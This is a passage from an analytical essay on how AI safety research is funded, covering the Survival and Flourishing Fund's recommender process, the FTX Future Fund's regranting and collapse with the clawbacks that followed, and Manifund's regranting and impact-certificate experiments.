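The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round since the second half of 2022 has ended above its estimate, although the second round of 2023 did so only because it counted $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also funded. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants when its bank balance fell, but Tallinn can see the recommendations before deciding how much to spend, so a strong set of applicants doesn't have to compete for a fixed sum.

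The 2025 round had a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks with three each, one for projects that use AI to strengthen individual freedom and one for projects that spread AI's benefits and power more fairly. The fund had expected each smaller track to direct $2 million to $4 million. The freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million (about $4.7 million per person) and the fairness recommenders $1.8 million (about $0.6 million per person). The gap presumably reflects how far Tallinn chose to defer to each recommender. It is weak evidence of how he values freedom and fairness, because recommenders often funded projects outside their own track, and only $1.11 million went to applications aimed at freedom alone.

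In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, including intelligence enhancement. Each new round had its own recommenders and a budget of $2 million to $4 million, and the fund planned to announce the results of these rounds by the end of November. It expected the main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million. Manifund's figure of $64 million, which includes money from Moskovitz, is more than twice the top of that range.

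The recommenders change from round to round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names three people on the main track, including the blogger Scott Alexander. None of the three is among the four main-track recommenders the fund named in 2025, though two others stayed anonymous. A group that was turned down one year might therefore succeed the next with the same plan, which is an advantage if the first panel made a mistake. Applicants will also find it harder to tailor a proposal to people they can't identify in advance. But a grantee that did good work can't count on renewal, because the people who liked its plan may have left the panel.

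### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a small group with no savings. The fund therefore gives some people, whom it calls speculators, money to grant before the round ends. Like regrantors, they use their own judgement. Most organisations receive the money within a month of a speculator's approval.

A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. If a group has received $50,000 and the round recommends $200,000, it gets another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group keeps the $50,000. Seven organisations in the 2025 list kept more than the round recommended, by $0.59 million in total. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000 in advance, and the round recommended $383,000.

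An applicant loses nothing by taking the advance, so every applicant should want one. It has also become almost a requirement, because only a speculation grant guarantees that the recommenders will consider an application. A recommender can bring in an application without one but rarely does, and more than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. An applicant therefore usually has to persuade a speculator before it can persuade one of twelve recommenders, and persuading a speculator is probably easier for people the speculators already know.

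### Matching pledges

The fund introduced matching pledges in 2025. Under a pledge, Tallinn pays only as the grantee raises money from other donors, and the grantee chooses the matching rate. At a rate of 2, Tallinn gives two dollars for each dollar from other donors, so a group with a $100,000 pledge has to raise $50,000 to claim it all. That year the fund recommended $8.83 million in matching pledges to 29 organisations, about a quarter of the total it recommended. It wants grantees to depend less on one donor, an aim Open Philanthropy shared when it expected MIRI to raise about half of its budget elsewhere.

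The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who opted for a pledge, taking into account the outside money they would have to raise. A lower rate meant raising more outside money, and so presumably a bigger boost, but also a greater risk of losing the pledged money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose a rate of 0.25 and had to raise about $2.8 million to claim the full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3 and needed to raise only $90,000 to claim $270,000.

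The boost makes sense if the pledge brings in money that donors would otherwise have spent on something less useful. But a well-connected group that already expects $3 million from another funder can choose a rate of 0.25 and collect both the boost and the pledge without persuading anybody new. A new group can't safely do the same, so pledges may favour organisations that already raise money easily. If they had time, recommenders could correct for this by asking where the outside money is likely to come from.

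### Two accounts from a recommender

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has been a recommender four times. He first served in the second round of 2021, when six recommenders directed $9.6 million. He thought the main problem then was too much money for too few known good projects. None of the six would have spent the whole budget if deciding alone. An applicant mostly had to persuade somebody that funding it was better than doing nothing, and the size of the grant then depended heavily on how much the applicant said it could use.

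Because of how the curves work, an applicant that says it could spend more gets more. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at the largest amount the applicant says it could spend. If the recommender stops giving when the next dollar is worth 4, an applicant that says it could use $200,000 gets $120,000. An equally good applicant that says it could use $400,000 gets $240,000. A recommender could bend the curve to correct for this, but Zvi thought that he and his colleagues had not corrected nearly enough. A group that gets the money is also under pressure to spend it and grow, because otherwise it will have a weaker case for asking for as much again.

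Zvi wrote that applicants could also improve their chances by having an easily understood story about their impact, fitting a familiar cause, avoiding any obvious risk of doing harm, and knowing insiders without being so close as to create a conflict of interest. Most of that round's money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement and Zvi does not consider himself part of it. Recommenders were short of time, which made the bias worse. They fell back on impressions they already had, and some six- and seven-figure grants received remarkably little investigation.

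By 2026 Zvi had the opposite complaint about money, and would gladly have recommended far more than the round had to give. The shortage of time was worse. Even after a first filter, more than 200 applications remained, and each recommender was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round. That is about nine minutes per application for a recommender who looks at all of them. If twelve recommenders divided the applications among themselves, each application would get about 1.8 hours of one person's attention, and the recommenders would allocate about $178,000 of the $64 million per hour of work. Zvi spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and already knew many of the applicants, but he still wrote that the process "was clearly breaking down".

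Another 2026 recommender was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*, describing the process as slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders. The recommender still rated the grants as moderately good, with probably more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. Nobody has measured this, but if the figure were 60%, the $64 million would do as much good as $38 million under the better system, so even small improvements would be worth a lot. Zvi accepts the post's specific criticisms but still thinks well of the process overall.

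In both accounts, he praises the other recommenders for playing fair. In 2021 he decided to state his real views even when a little strategic behavior could have moved a lot of money, and he believed the others did too. In 2026 he wrote that the fund is unusually good at getting everyone not to game the system and at excluding those who try. Tallinn can enforce this because he decides how much money each recommender directs and whom to invite back. The norm would be harder to maintain in a larger group whose members barely knew one another.

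### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's Lightcone Commons, which took over much of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, opens the same process to more donors. Anyone who plans to give away $100,000 or more in the year can take part. They can follow the platform's assessors, bring their own, or choose projects directly. They can see the applications before committing any money and can withdraw at any time before the round closes.

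Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $1 million wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, and a donor with $3 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 respectively of the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. By default, everyone on the platform can see the order in which each assessor would fund projects, so if an assessor ranks a popular project low to save money, the others can see that ranking.

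Applicants answer four questions about what they are doing, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. They can edit the answers later, and one application carries over from round to round. Habryka plans a round every three months, with the second due to finish in January 2027. He has dropped the special treatment of matching pledges, so assessors have to judge whether a pledge would bring in new money. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, but selected people can still make quick grants before a round ends. If the round later funds the same project, it first repays the budget of the person who made the quick grant, which gives these grantmakers a reason to back projects they expect the assessors to like.

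Assessors can ignore applications outside their field. Zvi, an assessor in the first round, expected this to solve the overload he had seen at the older fund. It should let assessors investigate fewer projects more thoroughly, but only the screening team might read an unusual application that falls outside every assessor's field. He expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, and the organisers later forecast $45 million.

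Assessors earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee may attract good people and pay for more careful work. But an assessor who advises donors to keep their money because this round's projects are weak earns nothing for that advice, even if it is right. Donors can protect themselves by reading the assessors' debates, and Habryka suggests that newcomers spend about ten hours doing so. Many of the new donors from AI companies will be busy and have little experience of grantmaking. They will have to decide which assessors to trust without the years Tallinn has had to watch his recommenders work.

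## The FTX Future Fund: fast delegated grants and a funder that collapsed

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than 100 people who worked separately, and it usually approved the grants they proposed within three days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, by contrast, work as a panel, and a round takes six to eight months. The Future Fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It disclosed at its launch that most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the exchange's founder. The Future Fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

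The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. FTX collapsed in November. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Some grantees never got the money the fund had promised them, and others had to pay back money they had already spent.

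### Three routes to a grant

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June 2022. The averages and shares below are calculated from its rounded totals.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $0.2M | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $0.4M | 19% |
| Projects the staff found | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 7% |

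Staff granted more than half the money in the most conventional way, by hearing about a project and funding it. Regranting mattered more in AI safety, where regrantors made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants.

The open call gave people three weeks to apply and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Staff decided on all but about 12% of the applications within about two weeks. First reviewers scored a fifth of the applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund accepted 18% of these, which comes to about 61 of the 69 grants. Either the first reviewers judged well or later reviewers tended to follow them.

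The fund had hoped that technology founders from outside effective altruism would propose new projects, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in the field. One commenter thought three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job to work out a plan. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, first heard of the fund in mid-April, after the call had closed. The fund judged that its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time they took as the open call did, and it had no immediate plans to hold another.

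### Giving other people the budget

Regranting means giving chosen individuals, called regrantors, a budget to grant at their own discretion. The fund began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) mainly argues that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. A regrantor might know a promising person years before that person would think of applying for a grant. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, which let him turn down a law firm that was waiting for his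 answer. The Long-Term Future Fund, with a median response time of 29 days, might well have answered too late.

Regranting also spreads funding decisions across more people. A committee whose members share a blind spot will keep rejecting the same good project, but a regrantor can fund it without a majority. The danger is that one overconfident regrantor can also start something harmful, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. To limit this risk, the fund largely trusted regrantors on how much good a project would do, while its own staff checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community.

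In the example of the twelve recommenders, a good project had a 72% chance of funding and a harmful one had a 31% chance without such a screen. A screen that stops half of the harmful projects and one in twenty good ones lowers the chance to 68% for a good project and 15% for a harmful one. The fund's staff found few grants they thought harmful, but they had about three days for each and depended heavily on the regrantor's description.

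Staff would have missed most of the regrants on their own. But they thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion. If so, regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and only occasionally by backing something staff would have refused. Staff were judging their own programme after a few months, when most of the projects had little to show.

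Regranting also puts another decision-maker between donor and researcher, and the fund's terms gave regrantors reasons to spend. The fund paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants, though volume is much easier to measure, and their unspent budgets expired at the end of the trial. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported projects they had started, which rewarded them for finding good projects but also for guessing what the staff would like.

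Many regrantors resisted the pressure to spend or were too busy to feel it. By June more than half had made no grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for about three-quarters of the money, so the trial's value depended on a few decisions. Regranting took less than half as much of the team's time per dollar as the open call, but that excludes the regrantors' own time.

### Friends and conflicts of interest

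The fund encouraged regrantors to look for easy opportunities in their own networks. Regranting is justified by this local knowledge, but the people a regrantor knows well enough to judge without an application are likely to include friends and colleagues, which often creates a conflict of interest.

Staff checked each recommendation for such conflicts. Neither the announcement nor the June report explains what counted as a conflict, or whether a regrantor could fund a friend after disclosing the friendship. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 rules were clearer, since they barred recommenders from funding groups with which the recommenders had a conflict.

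The fund published many of its grants but kept the list of regrantors private. Commenters on the June report defended this because they expected a public list to bring regrantors a flood of requests and proposals tailored to each regrantor's tastes. One said a former grantmaker had left the role partly because so many people flattered them. But secrecy kept outsiders from seeing whether a grant had gone to a regrantor's friend, and it gave an advantage to applicants who knew a regrantor. The same commenter suggested that regrantors could anonymously describe what they were looking for and attach an application form. Strangers could then have applied, although favours to friends would have stayed hidden.

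The fund planned to review the grants systematically once the trial ended in the autumn. FTX failed a few weeks later. Manifund has since tried regranting on a smaller scale.

### What grantees lost in November 2022

On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's whole team resigned. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded the grants. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reports that they were devastated that many committed grants would probably go unpaid.

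A promised grant that falls through can harm a grantee that has already acted on the promise. A group with $100,000 in the bank and a promise of $500,000 might hire four people at a total cost of $40,000 a month. If the grant never arrives, the group has two and a half months to replace the money or lay off the new staff, while many other groups are also looking for money.

A funder's encouragement can also leave a grantee with lasting costs, even if the funder never promised money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka runs, operates the forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven. Habryka writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that FTX never paid directly for Lighthaven but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. It ran out of money in early 2023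 and later cut its spending from $8 million a year to $3 million, but it still owed about $1 million a year in interest on the campus.

### Why a spent grant could be reclaimed

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, whose managers collect what they can for the people the company owes. A clawback is a legal demand that a grantee return money already received. American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some payments from the two years before the bankruptcy, including those the company made to defraud its creditors and those it made while insolvent without receiving fair value.

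If a company accepts $100 from each of ten customers, gives $400 to a charity and then fails, it has $600 left and can repay each customer only $60. If the charity returns the $400, every customer is repaid in full, but the charity has to find money it may have spent months ago. An innocent party must bear the loss, and the law favours the customers, who never agreed to donate.

An honest recipient can keep a payment to the extent that it gave the company something of value in return. A caterer who fed FTX's staff at a normal price therefore has a good defence. A charity that did excellent research with FTX's money usually doesn't, even if it spent everything exactly as agreed, because FTX got nothing it could have used to repay its customers.

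A 1998 US law protects many gifts that individuals make to charities. It doesn't cover gifts from companies, and Habryka has argued that it should. He says several judges have had to rule against nonprofits even though they thought the outcome was unfair, and have called for reform. A commenter replied that the 1998 protection doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors, so extending it to companies would not have saved FTX's grantees. The commenter also warned that if only very recent gifts could be reclaimed, a company about to fail would be tempted to give its money to charity before creditors could get it. This argument is strong in FTX's case because Lightcone received all its transfers between March and October 2022.

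By May 2024 most FTX customers expected to recover about 118% of their claims, according to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024). This made taking money back from charities look less urgent. But the court had valued the claims at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, so many customers were still worse off than if FTX had returned their coins. Some had also sold their claims to investors for as little as a tenth of face value, so the repayments on those claims went to the investors.

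### What the settlements show

Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, repaid $26,786,503, all the money its British and American charities had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. The American charity's share was $22.5 million. Habryka wrote in *Habryka’s quick takes* that the court papers about that payment seemed very relevant to anyone who might face a clawback. BERI, which supports university research on existential risk, also settled by returning all its FTX money.

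Lightcone couldn't do that. By Habryka's account, it had received about $4 million and had spent or committed nearly all of it when FTX failed. It offered the estate about $700,000, most of its assets and cash. The estate refused without a counter-offer and sued for about $5 million. The extra $1 million was a deposit FTX paid into escrow, and Habryka says Lightcone never owned it. The sale the deposit was for closed a week before the bankruptcy, and none of his contacts at FTX were there to take the money back.

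Lightcone was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor lends a project its charitable status and takes legal responsibility for it, so the estate sued the Center as well. A donor to one project can therefore put the sponsor's other work at risk. The estate also sued a new nonprofit, with $50 in its bank account, that Habryka had set up for future projects.

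The parties settled for $1.7 million. Lightcone's legal fees were about 15% of the $4 million FTX had given it, bringing the total cost to roughly $2.3 million, or 58% of that funding. Habryka says he spent most of his energy for a year on the case. He had followed his lawyers' advice not to answer some of the estate's early messages, which he later thought was probably a mistake.

Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay Lightcone only half of what the fund recommends until he has held back $1.29 million, which will take $2.58 million in recommendations. An AI safety donor therefore covered this cost of FTX's fraud at first, but Lightcone will bear most of it through smaller grants.

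Lightcone returned a smaller share than Effective Ventures, which had the money or donors willing to provide it. An estate has less to gain from pursuing a grantee that can't pay, but the grantee may still face a long and expensive lawsuit.

The estate generally had until November 2024 to sue, so for two years researchers who had spent a grant on rent could not be sure they wouldn't have to repay it. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on cryptocurrency, counted more than thirty suits filed within a few days that month, several of them against political committees and nonprofits. A forum post, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, then told grantees that they should be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. One commenter in New Zealand would not feel certain until that country's six-year limit had passed. Another decided the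 legal danger was over and donated the full amount of the grant to GiveDirectly and a fund for GiveWell's top charities.

### A funder the grantees could not monitor

FTX reversed the usual principal-agent problem, because its grantees couldn't see where the money came from. King's point that principals can also take hidden actions applies especially strongly here, because the grantees risked having to repay money they had already spent.

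Grantees had little chance of detecting the fraud. A law firm that Effective Ventures hired held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of it. Some people in the movement said that Bankman-Fried had behaved unethically years earlier at Alameda Research, his trading firm. Grantees could have asked about that, much as a funder asks for references. A bad reference might have made them cautious, but would not have revealed that customers' deposits were missing.

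Grantees also had little incentive to investigate. If a proper check on FTX had cost $50,000, nobody with a $40,000 grant would have paid for it. Splitting the cost across all 262 grants and investments would have reduced it to about $190 each, but nobody organised that, and each grantee might have worried about offending the funder. An independent audit that the donor pays for and publishes would avoid both problems. The commenter who disagreed with Habryka suggested that strong legal protection for large company gifts might depend on the donor having such an audit.

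### Filling the gap

Open Philanthropy paused most of its new funding for work on the long-term future but promised to honour its existing commitments and consider urgent requests. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it then invited applications from people whose FTX grants had not arrived and from people who wanted to set money aside to return. Bastian Stern, who posted the offer, said that donors giving at least $100,000 could contribute to this effort or ask to see suitable applications.

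Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans, and it listed its grants to affected organisations separately. It held applicants to its usual standard, so it could still reject a project that only the Future Fund had liked. It also declined to help Lightcone repay the FTX estate. Open Philanthropy had good reason not to guarantee another funder's grants, but this meant grantees could not rely on it to replace the money they lost.

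Effective Ventures responded by checking its donors more rigorously and hiring more lawyers. It also began turning its projects into independent organisations, which should keep a claim against one from reaching the others. Lightcone asked its readers for $3 million and came to rely more on event income, which reached about $1.8 million in 2024.

The timing of payments also affects how much a grantee loses when a funder collapses. Suppose a funder promises $400,000 and collapses when the grantee has spent half of it. If the grantee received everything in advance and settles with the estate by returning 43%, about the share Lightcone paid, it is $172,000 short of what it needs to finish. If it had received only half, it would return $86,000 and lose the unpaid $200,000, leaving it $286,000 short. Advance payment is better for the grantee unless the estate recovers everything it paid out, in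 which case the shortfall is $400,000 either way.

Having several funders helps if they don't fail together. If four funders each have an independent 2% chance of collapsing in a year, a grantee that relies on all four has an 8% chance of losing at least one that year but almost no chance of losing them all. FTX's collapse showed that funders are far from independent. The Future Fund had given $15 million to Longview for its own grantmaking, so a grantee with money from both was also partly relying on FTX through Longview. The surviving funders also had more applicants just as money became scarcer. Coefficient is expected to provide more than half of the field's money in 2026, so few grantees can find four funders of similar size.

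## Manifund: regranting, impact certificates and paying for results afterwards

The FTX Future Fund planned to review its regrants at the end of the trial programme, but FTX collapsed first. Manifund has run a smaller regranting programme in AI safety every year since 2023. It names its regrantors, lists their grants and publishes many of their reasons, so outsiders can check its choices in a way they couldn't check the Future Fund's. By July 2026 the regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

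Manifund also wants giving to work more like investing, so that people who back good projects early end up with more money to give. It has valued its best-known grant as if the grant were a stake in a start-up. It has run several small markets in which investors could buy a share of the credit for a charitable project and sell it once the results were known.

### Regranting in public

In the 2025 programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Most of them work at AI companies or safety organisations and make grants on the side. Manifund (2025) would like them to spend at least five hours a month on grantmaking and to look among people they know for small new projects that larger funders haven't heard of yet. The money can reach a grantee within a week of a recommendation.

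The average grant was about $14,000, but five projects received 43% of the money. Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, got the most, $365,000 from five regrantors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had asked Forethought to apply, gave $200,000 of that. Lightcone Infrastructure, which is neither small nor new, got $135,000, partly because two regrantors thought it had trouble raising money from the usual funders.

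The published reasons vary in depth. Richard Ngo's explanation for giving $100,000 to Apart Research, which helps newcomers do AI safety research, is one sentence long. Two of the regrantors who funded Lightcone mentioned possible conflicts of interest, so readers can discount their praise. But the record doesn't show whom regrantors passed over.

Manifund's regrantors and grantees also come from a small group of people. Several of the 2025 regrantors had received Manifund money for their own projects or came from organisations that had. Manifund included Tamay Besiroglu, by then at Mechanize, among the first ten it announced, though the published list shows no grants from him in that programme.

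For 2026, Manifund (2026) wants at least $2 million and hopes for $5 million. With the larger sum, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. The remaining $1 million would presumably top up the budgets of those who do well. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because most people in the field know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. It supports adding regrantors more than it supports doubling the budgets of existing ones, whose second $100,000 may be worse than their first.

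Manifund is also asking regrantors who work at AI companies, some of whom can now sell their shares, to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. Regrantors who give away their own money aren't acting on behalf of another donor, which removes one step of the principal-agent problem.

### A grant valued at 53 times its cost

In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The group became the research organisation Timaeus. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

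Manifund (2026) estimates what its regrants to Timaeus would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant. That share is $32 million, 53 times what Timaeus raised. Manifund then multiplies its $143,000 in regrants by 53 and gets $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all regranting to date.

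The result depends heavily on a few choices. Manifund considers 20% conservative, since about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but at anything below 14% the one grant no longer covers the whole programme. The calculation also assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its impact every year, but it leaves out how those sales would dilute earlier investors' stakes, as happens when a start-up issues new shares to raise money. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold 20% of itself each time, the first investors would have kept only 51% of their original stake.

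| Assumption | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|
| As Manifund calculates it | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit for Resolution | $3.8M |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 20%, and each later round sells a fifth of it | $3.9M |
| Timaeus gets 20%, and the regrants raised its chance of success by 10 percentage points | $3.2M |

The last row is about counterfactual impact. Richardson (2025) wrote *Reviewing AI safety regranting* as a new Manifund employee. He thinks Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway, and that the regrants helped it start several months sooner. Even $3.2 million is 22 times what the regrants cost, so they still look like an excellent use of money, but that sum doesn't cover the cost of the other 200 projects.

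A more basic problem is that the measure is based on another funder's spending. If Coefficient had paid Resolution twice as much for the same research, the regrants would look twice as good. Coefficient also expected to give more than twice as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, which raises the apparent return on any early grant to a group it later funded.

Later funders may also have been following the earlier ones. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored Hoogland. Two of the others added money because of Hubinger's endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*. Hoogland is fairly sure that this visible support helped him get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If each funder relied partly on the one before, the large grant at the end is weaker evidence that the first judgement was right.

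The measure also conflicts with Manifund's advice to its regrantors to find projects that Coefficient would miss, because a regrantor who wanted a high score would look for projects that Coefficient would like.

Manifund chose this example because it succeeded, and says that under hits-based giving a few successes can prove a programme's value. That is true of past rounds if the successes are measured properly, but it is less helpful to a donor deciding whether to fund the next one. Suppose each project has a one in 400 chance of a success this large and is otherwise worth nothing. A programme of 201 projects would on average recover $3.8 million, less than it cost, but would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such success to cite.

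Richardson offers more direct evidence. The project aimed to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing, and after numerous papers he thinks it was. He also says he isn't well placed to judge how likely the research is to succeed.

Manifund's list of its best grants includes cheaper and more tangible successes. Neuronpedia received $2,500 in 2023, its first funding, and now provides tools that DeepMind and Anthropic use to study what happens inside their models. Joel Becker, another regrantor, spent $7,200 on five weeks of research by the philosopher Rob Long, who later founded Eleos AI, a group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. In each case a regrantor knew enough about the person or project to fund it before there was much to show a larger funder.

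### Buying the credit for finished work

Retroactive funding means paying for work after its results can be seen. It would turn sums like the $7.6 million for Manifund's regrantors, which nobody actually paid, into real payments. It often relies on impact certificates, which are tradable claims on the credit for a project. A later funder may buy these certificates. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, wrote about them in November 2014, according to *Certificate of impact*, a reference page on the idea.

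The next year he and the researcher Katja Grace tried it with $10,000 of awards. *$10k of experimental EA funding* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) invited people to sell a share of the credit for something good they had already done, with each seller choosing the size of the share, up to about half. Sellers were to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo the project's benefits for that money. Without that rule, a seller might take any sum for finished work, and the price would be a poor measure of what the work was worth.

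The first round drew eight submissions. The buyers paid $600 for half of a post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works, valuing it at $1,200, and $400 for 3% of some parties that Oliver Habryka had organised for readers of a Harry Potter fan novel, valuing them at about $13,000. The buyers did not evaluate three submissions, according to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), including one for mentoring, whose value seemed too hard to assess, and one for persuading someone to translate papers, which was hard to separate from the translation itself.

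Prices also moved a lot between rounds. In the second round, the buyers paid $1,000 for one-seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne. In the third, they paid $1,700 for another seventieth, which raised the implied value of the whole from $70,000 to $119,000.

The Impact Purchase (2015) had spent only half its money by the last round. It dropped an auction meant to make sellers state honest prices, because the auction took too much of everyone's time, and warned that its evaluations would be "unapologetically arbitrary, rough, and biased". Careful evaluation is too much work for a $1,000 payment, a problem the Long-Term Future Fund also had with its small grants.

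### How investors would price a certificate

Christiano and Grace paid for work that people had already done without their money. A researcher who needs a salary now can instead sell the certificate to an investor, who hopes to resell it later. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing something a later funder would pay $1 million for, and otherwise produces nothing. An investor who bought ten such certificates could expect one to pay off, so each is worth about $100,000. If the project costs $80,000, investors can fund it without a grantmaker's approval.

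Delay and risk lower the price. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay only $75,000 if the payment were three years away, so the $80,000 project would not go ahead. The later funder may also no longer exist by then. *Impact Markets*, a July 2022 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mentioned the FTX Future Fund as a possible buyer, four months before FTX collapsed.

Certificates help the later funder most when investors are better than the funder at choosing projects. In one of Alexander's examples, every project costs $1 million and every success does $5 million worth of good. A funder that picks a success one time in four spends $4 million per success. An investor who picks a success half the time spends only $2 million, so both gain if the investor sells at $3 million. But if everybody can see that a project will succeed, the funder could have funded it directly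 for $1 million. With certificates it may have to pay up to $5 million, and the profit goes to whoever bought the certificate first.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the grantee bears the risk, but selling a certificate passes it to an investor who may mind it less. However, a grantee who has sold the whole certificate no longer gains financially from success, so the investor now has the problem of hidden action.

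### Harm that costs investors nothing

Investors can also profit from projects that nobody should fund. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post by Owen Cotton-Barratt and the forum user Ofer, explains why. Cotton-Barratt had bought certificates in the 2015 experiment.

Suppose a project is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. On average it does $0.5 million of harm, so a careful grantmaker would refuse it. But its certificate sells for $1 million if the project goes well and is worth nothing if it goes badly, since the price can't fall below zero. Before the result is known, investors would therefore pay up to $500,000 for the certificate, as much as they would for one from a project with the same chance of doing $1 million of good and no risk of harm.

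Cotton-Barratt and Ofer were especially concerned about fields like AI safety, where a well-meant project can spread dangerous information or intensify competition between AI companies. They also pointed out that people who build such a market have the same one-sided incentive if they hope to sell the credit for building it.

One remedy is for the later funder never to pay more than a project was worth in expectation at the start. The project above would then earn nothing even if it went well. But people who know that a gamble paid off tend to overestimate how sensible it was, and other buyers may not follow the rule. If investors see a 20% chance that a careless buyer with $1 million will turn up, the certificate is still worth $100,000.

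Investors could instead put up collateral, which they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, $1 million of collateral would reduce the certificate's value to zero. But someone would have to set the amount in advance, and a rival market could attract investors by requiring none.

If insurance were compulsory, insurers would make that forecast, and they would charge at least $1 million to cover a 50% chance of $2 million in damage. That is more than the certificate could sell for, so the project would not go ahead. Insurance can work for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe caused by AI.

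Letting people bet against certificates doesn't solve the problem. One commenter imagined a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificate would sell for $1 million. The certificate is therefore worth $100,000 to an investor, so anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average, however much harm the project does.

A market's operators can also refuse to list dangerous projects, much as the Future Fund's staff screened regrants for possible harm. This is probably the most practical remedy, but it requires people who can recognise the danger in advance, and certificates were supposed to reduce the need for that kind of expert judgement.

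A team building an impact market replied that it had spent most of nine months on the risks, and that prizes already create similar incentives. The comparison is fair, but prizes don't usually have investors who will fund a dangerous attempt.

### What happened when people tried it

Most trials have involved small sums and had little to do with AI safety. The largest payments came in 2023, when Alexander and the founders of Manifund promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later five judges valued the results, and Alexander offered to buy at the median valuation. At those prices only one project would have made a profit, so he and Austin Chen of Manifund raised their offers for two others they liked. They paid about $31,000 in all, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*.

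The most profitable certificate was for a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. One investor bought all of it for $300 and got back $7,500. The teacher had kept no share, so he earned nothing from the rise in value, but he went on teaching. He resembles the motivated agents in Besley and Ghatak's model, who need little or no bonus.

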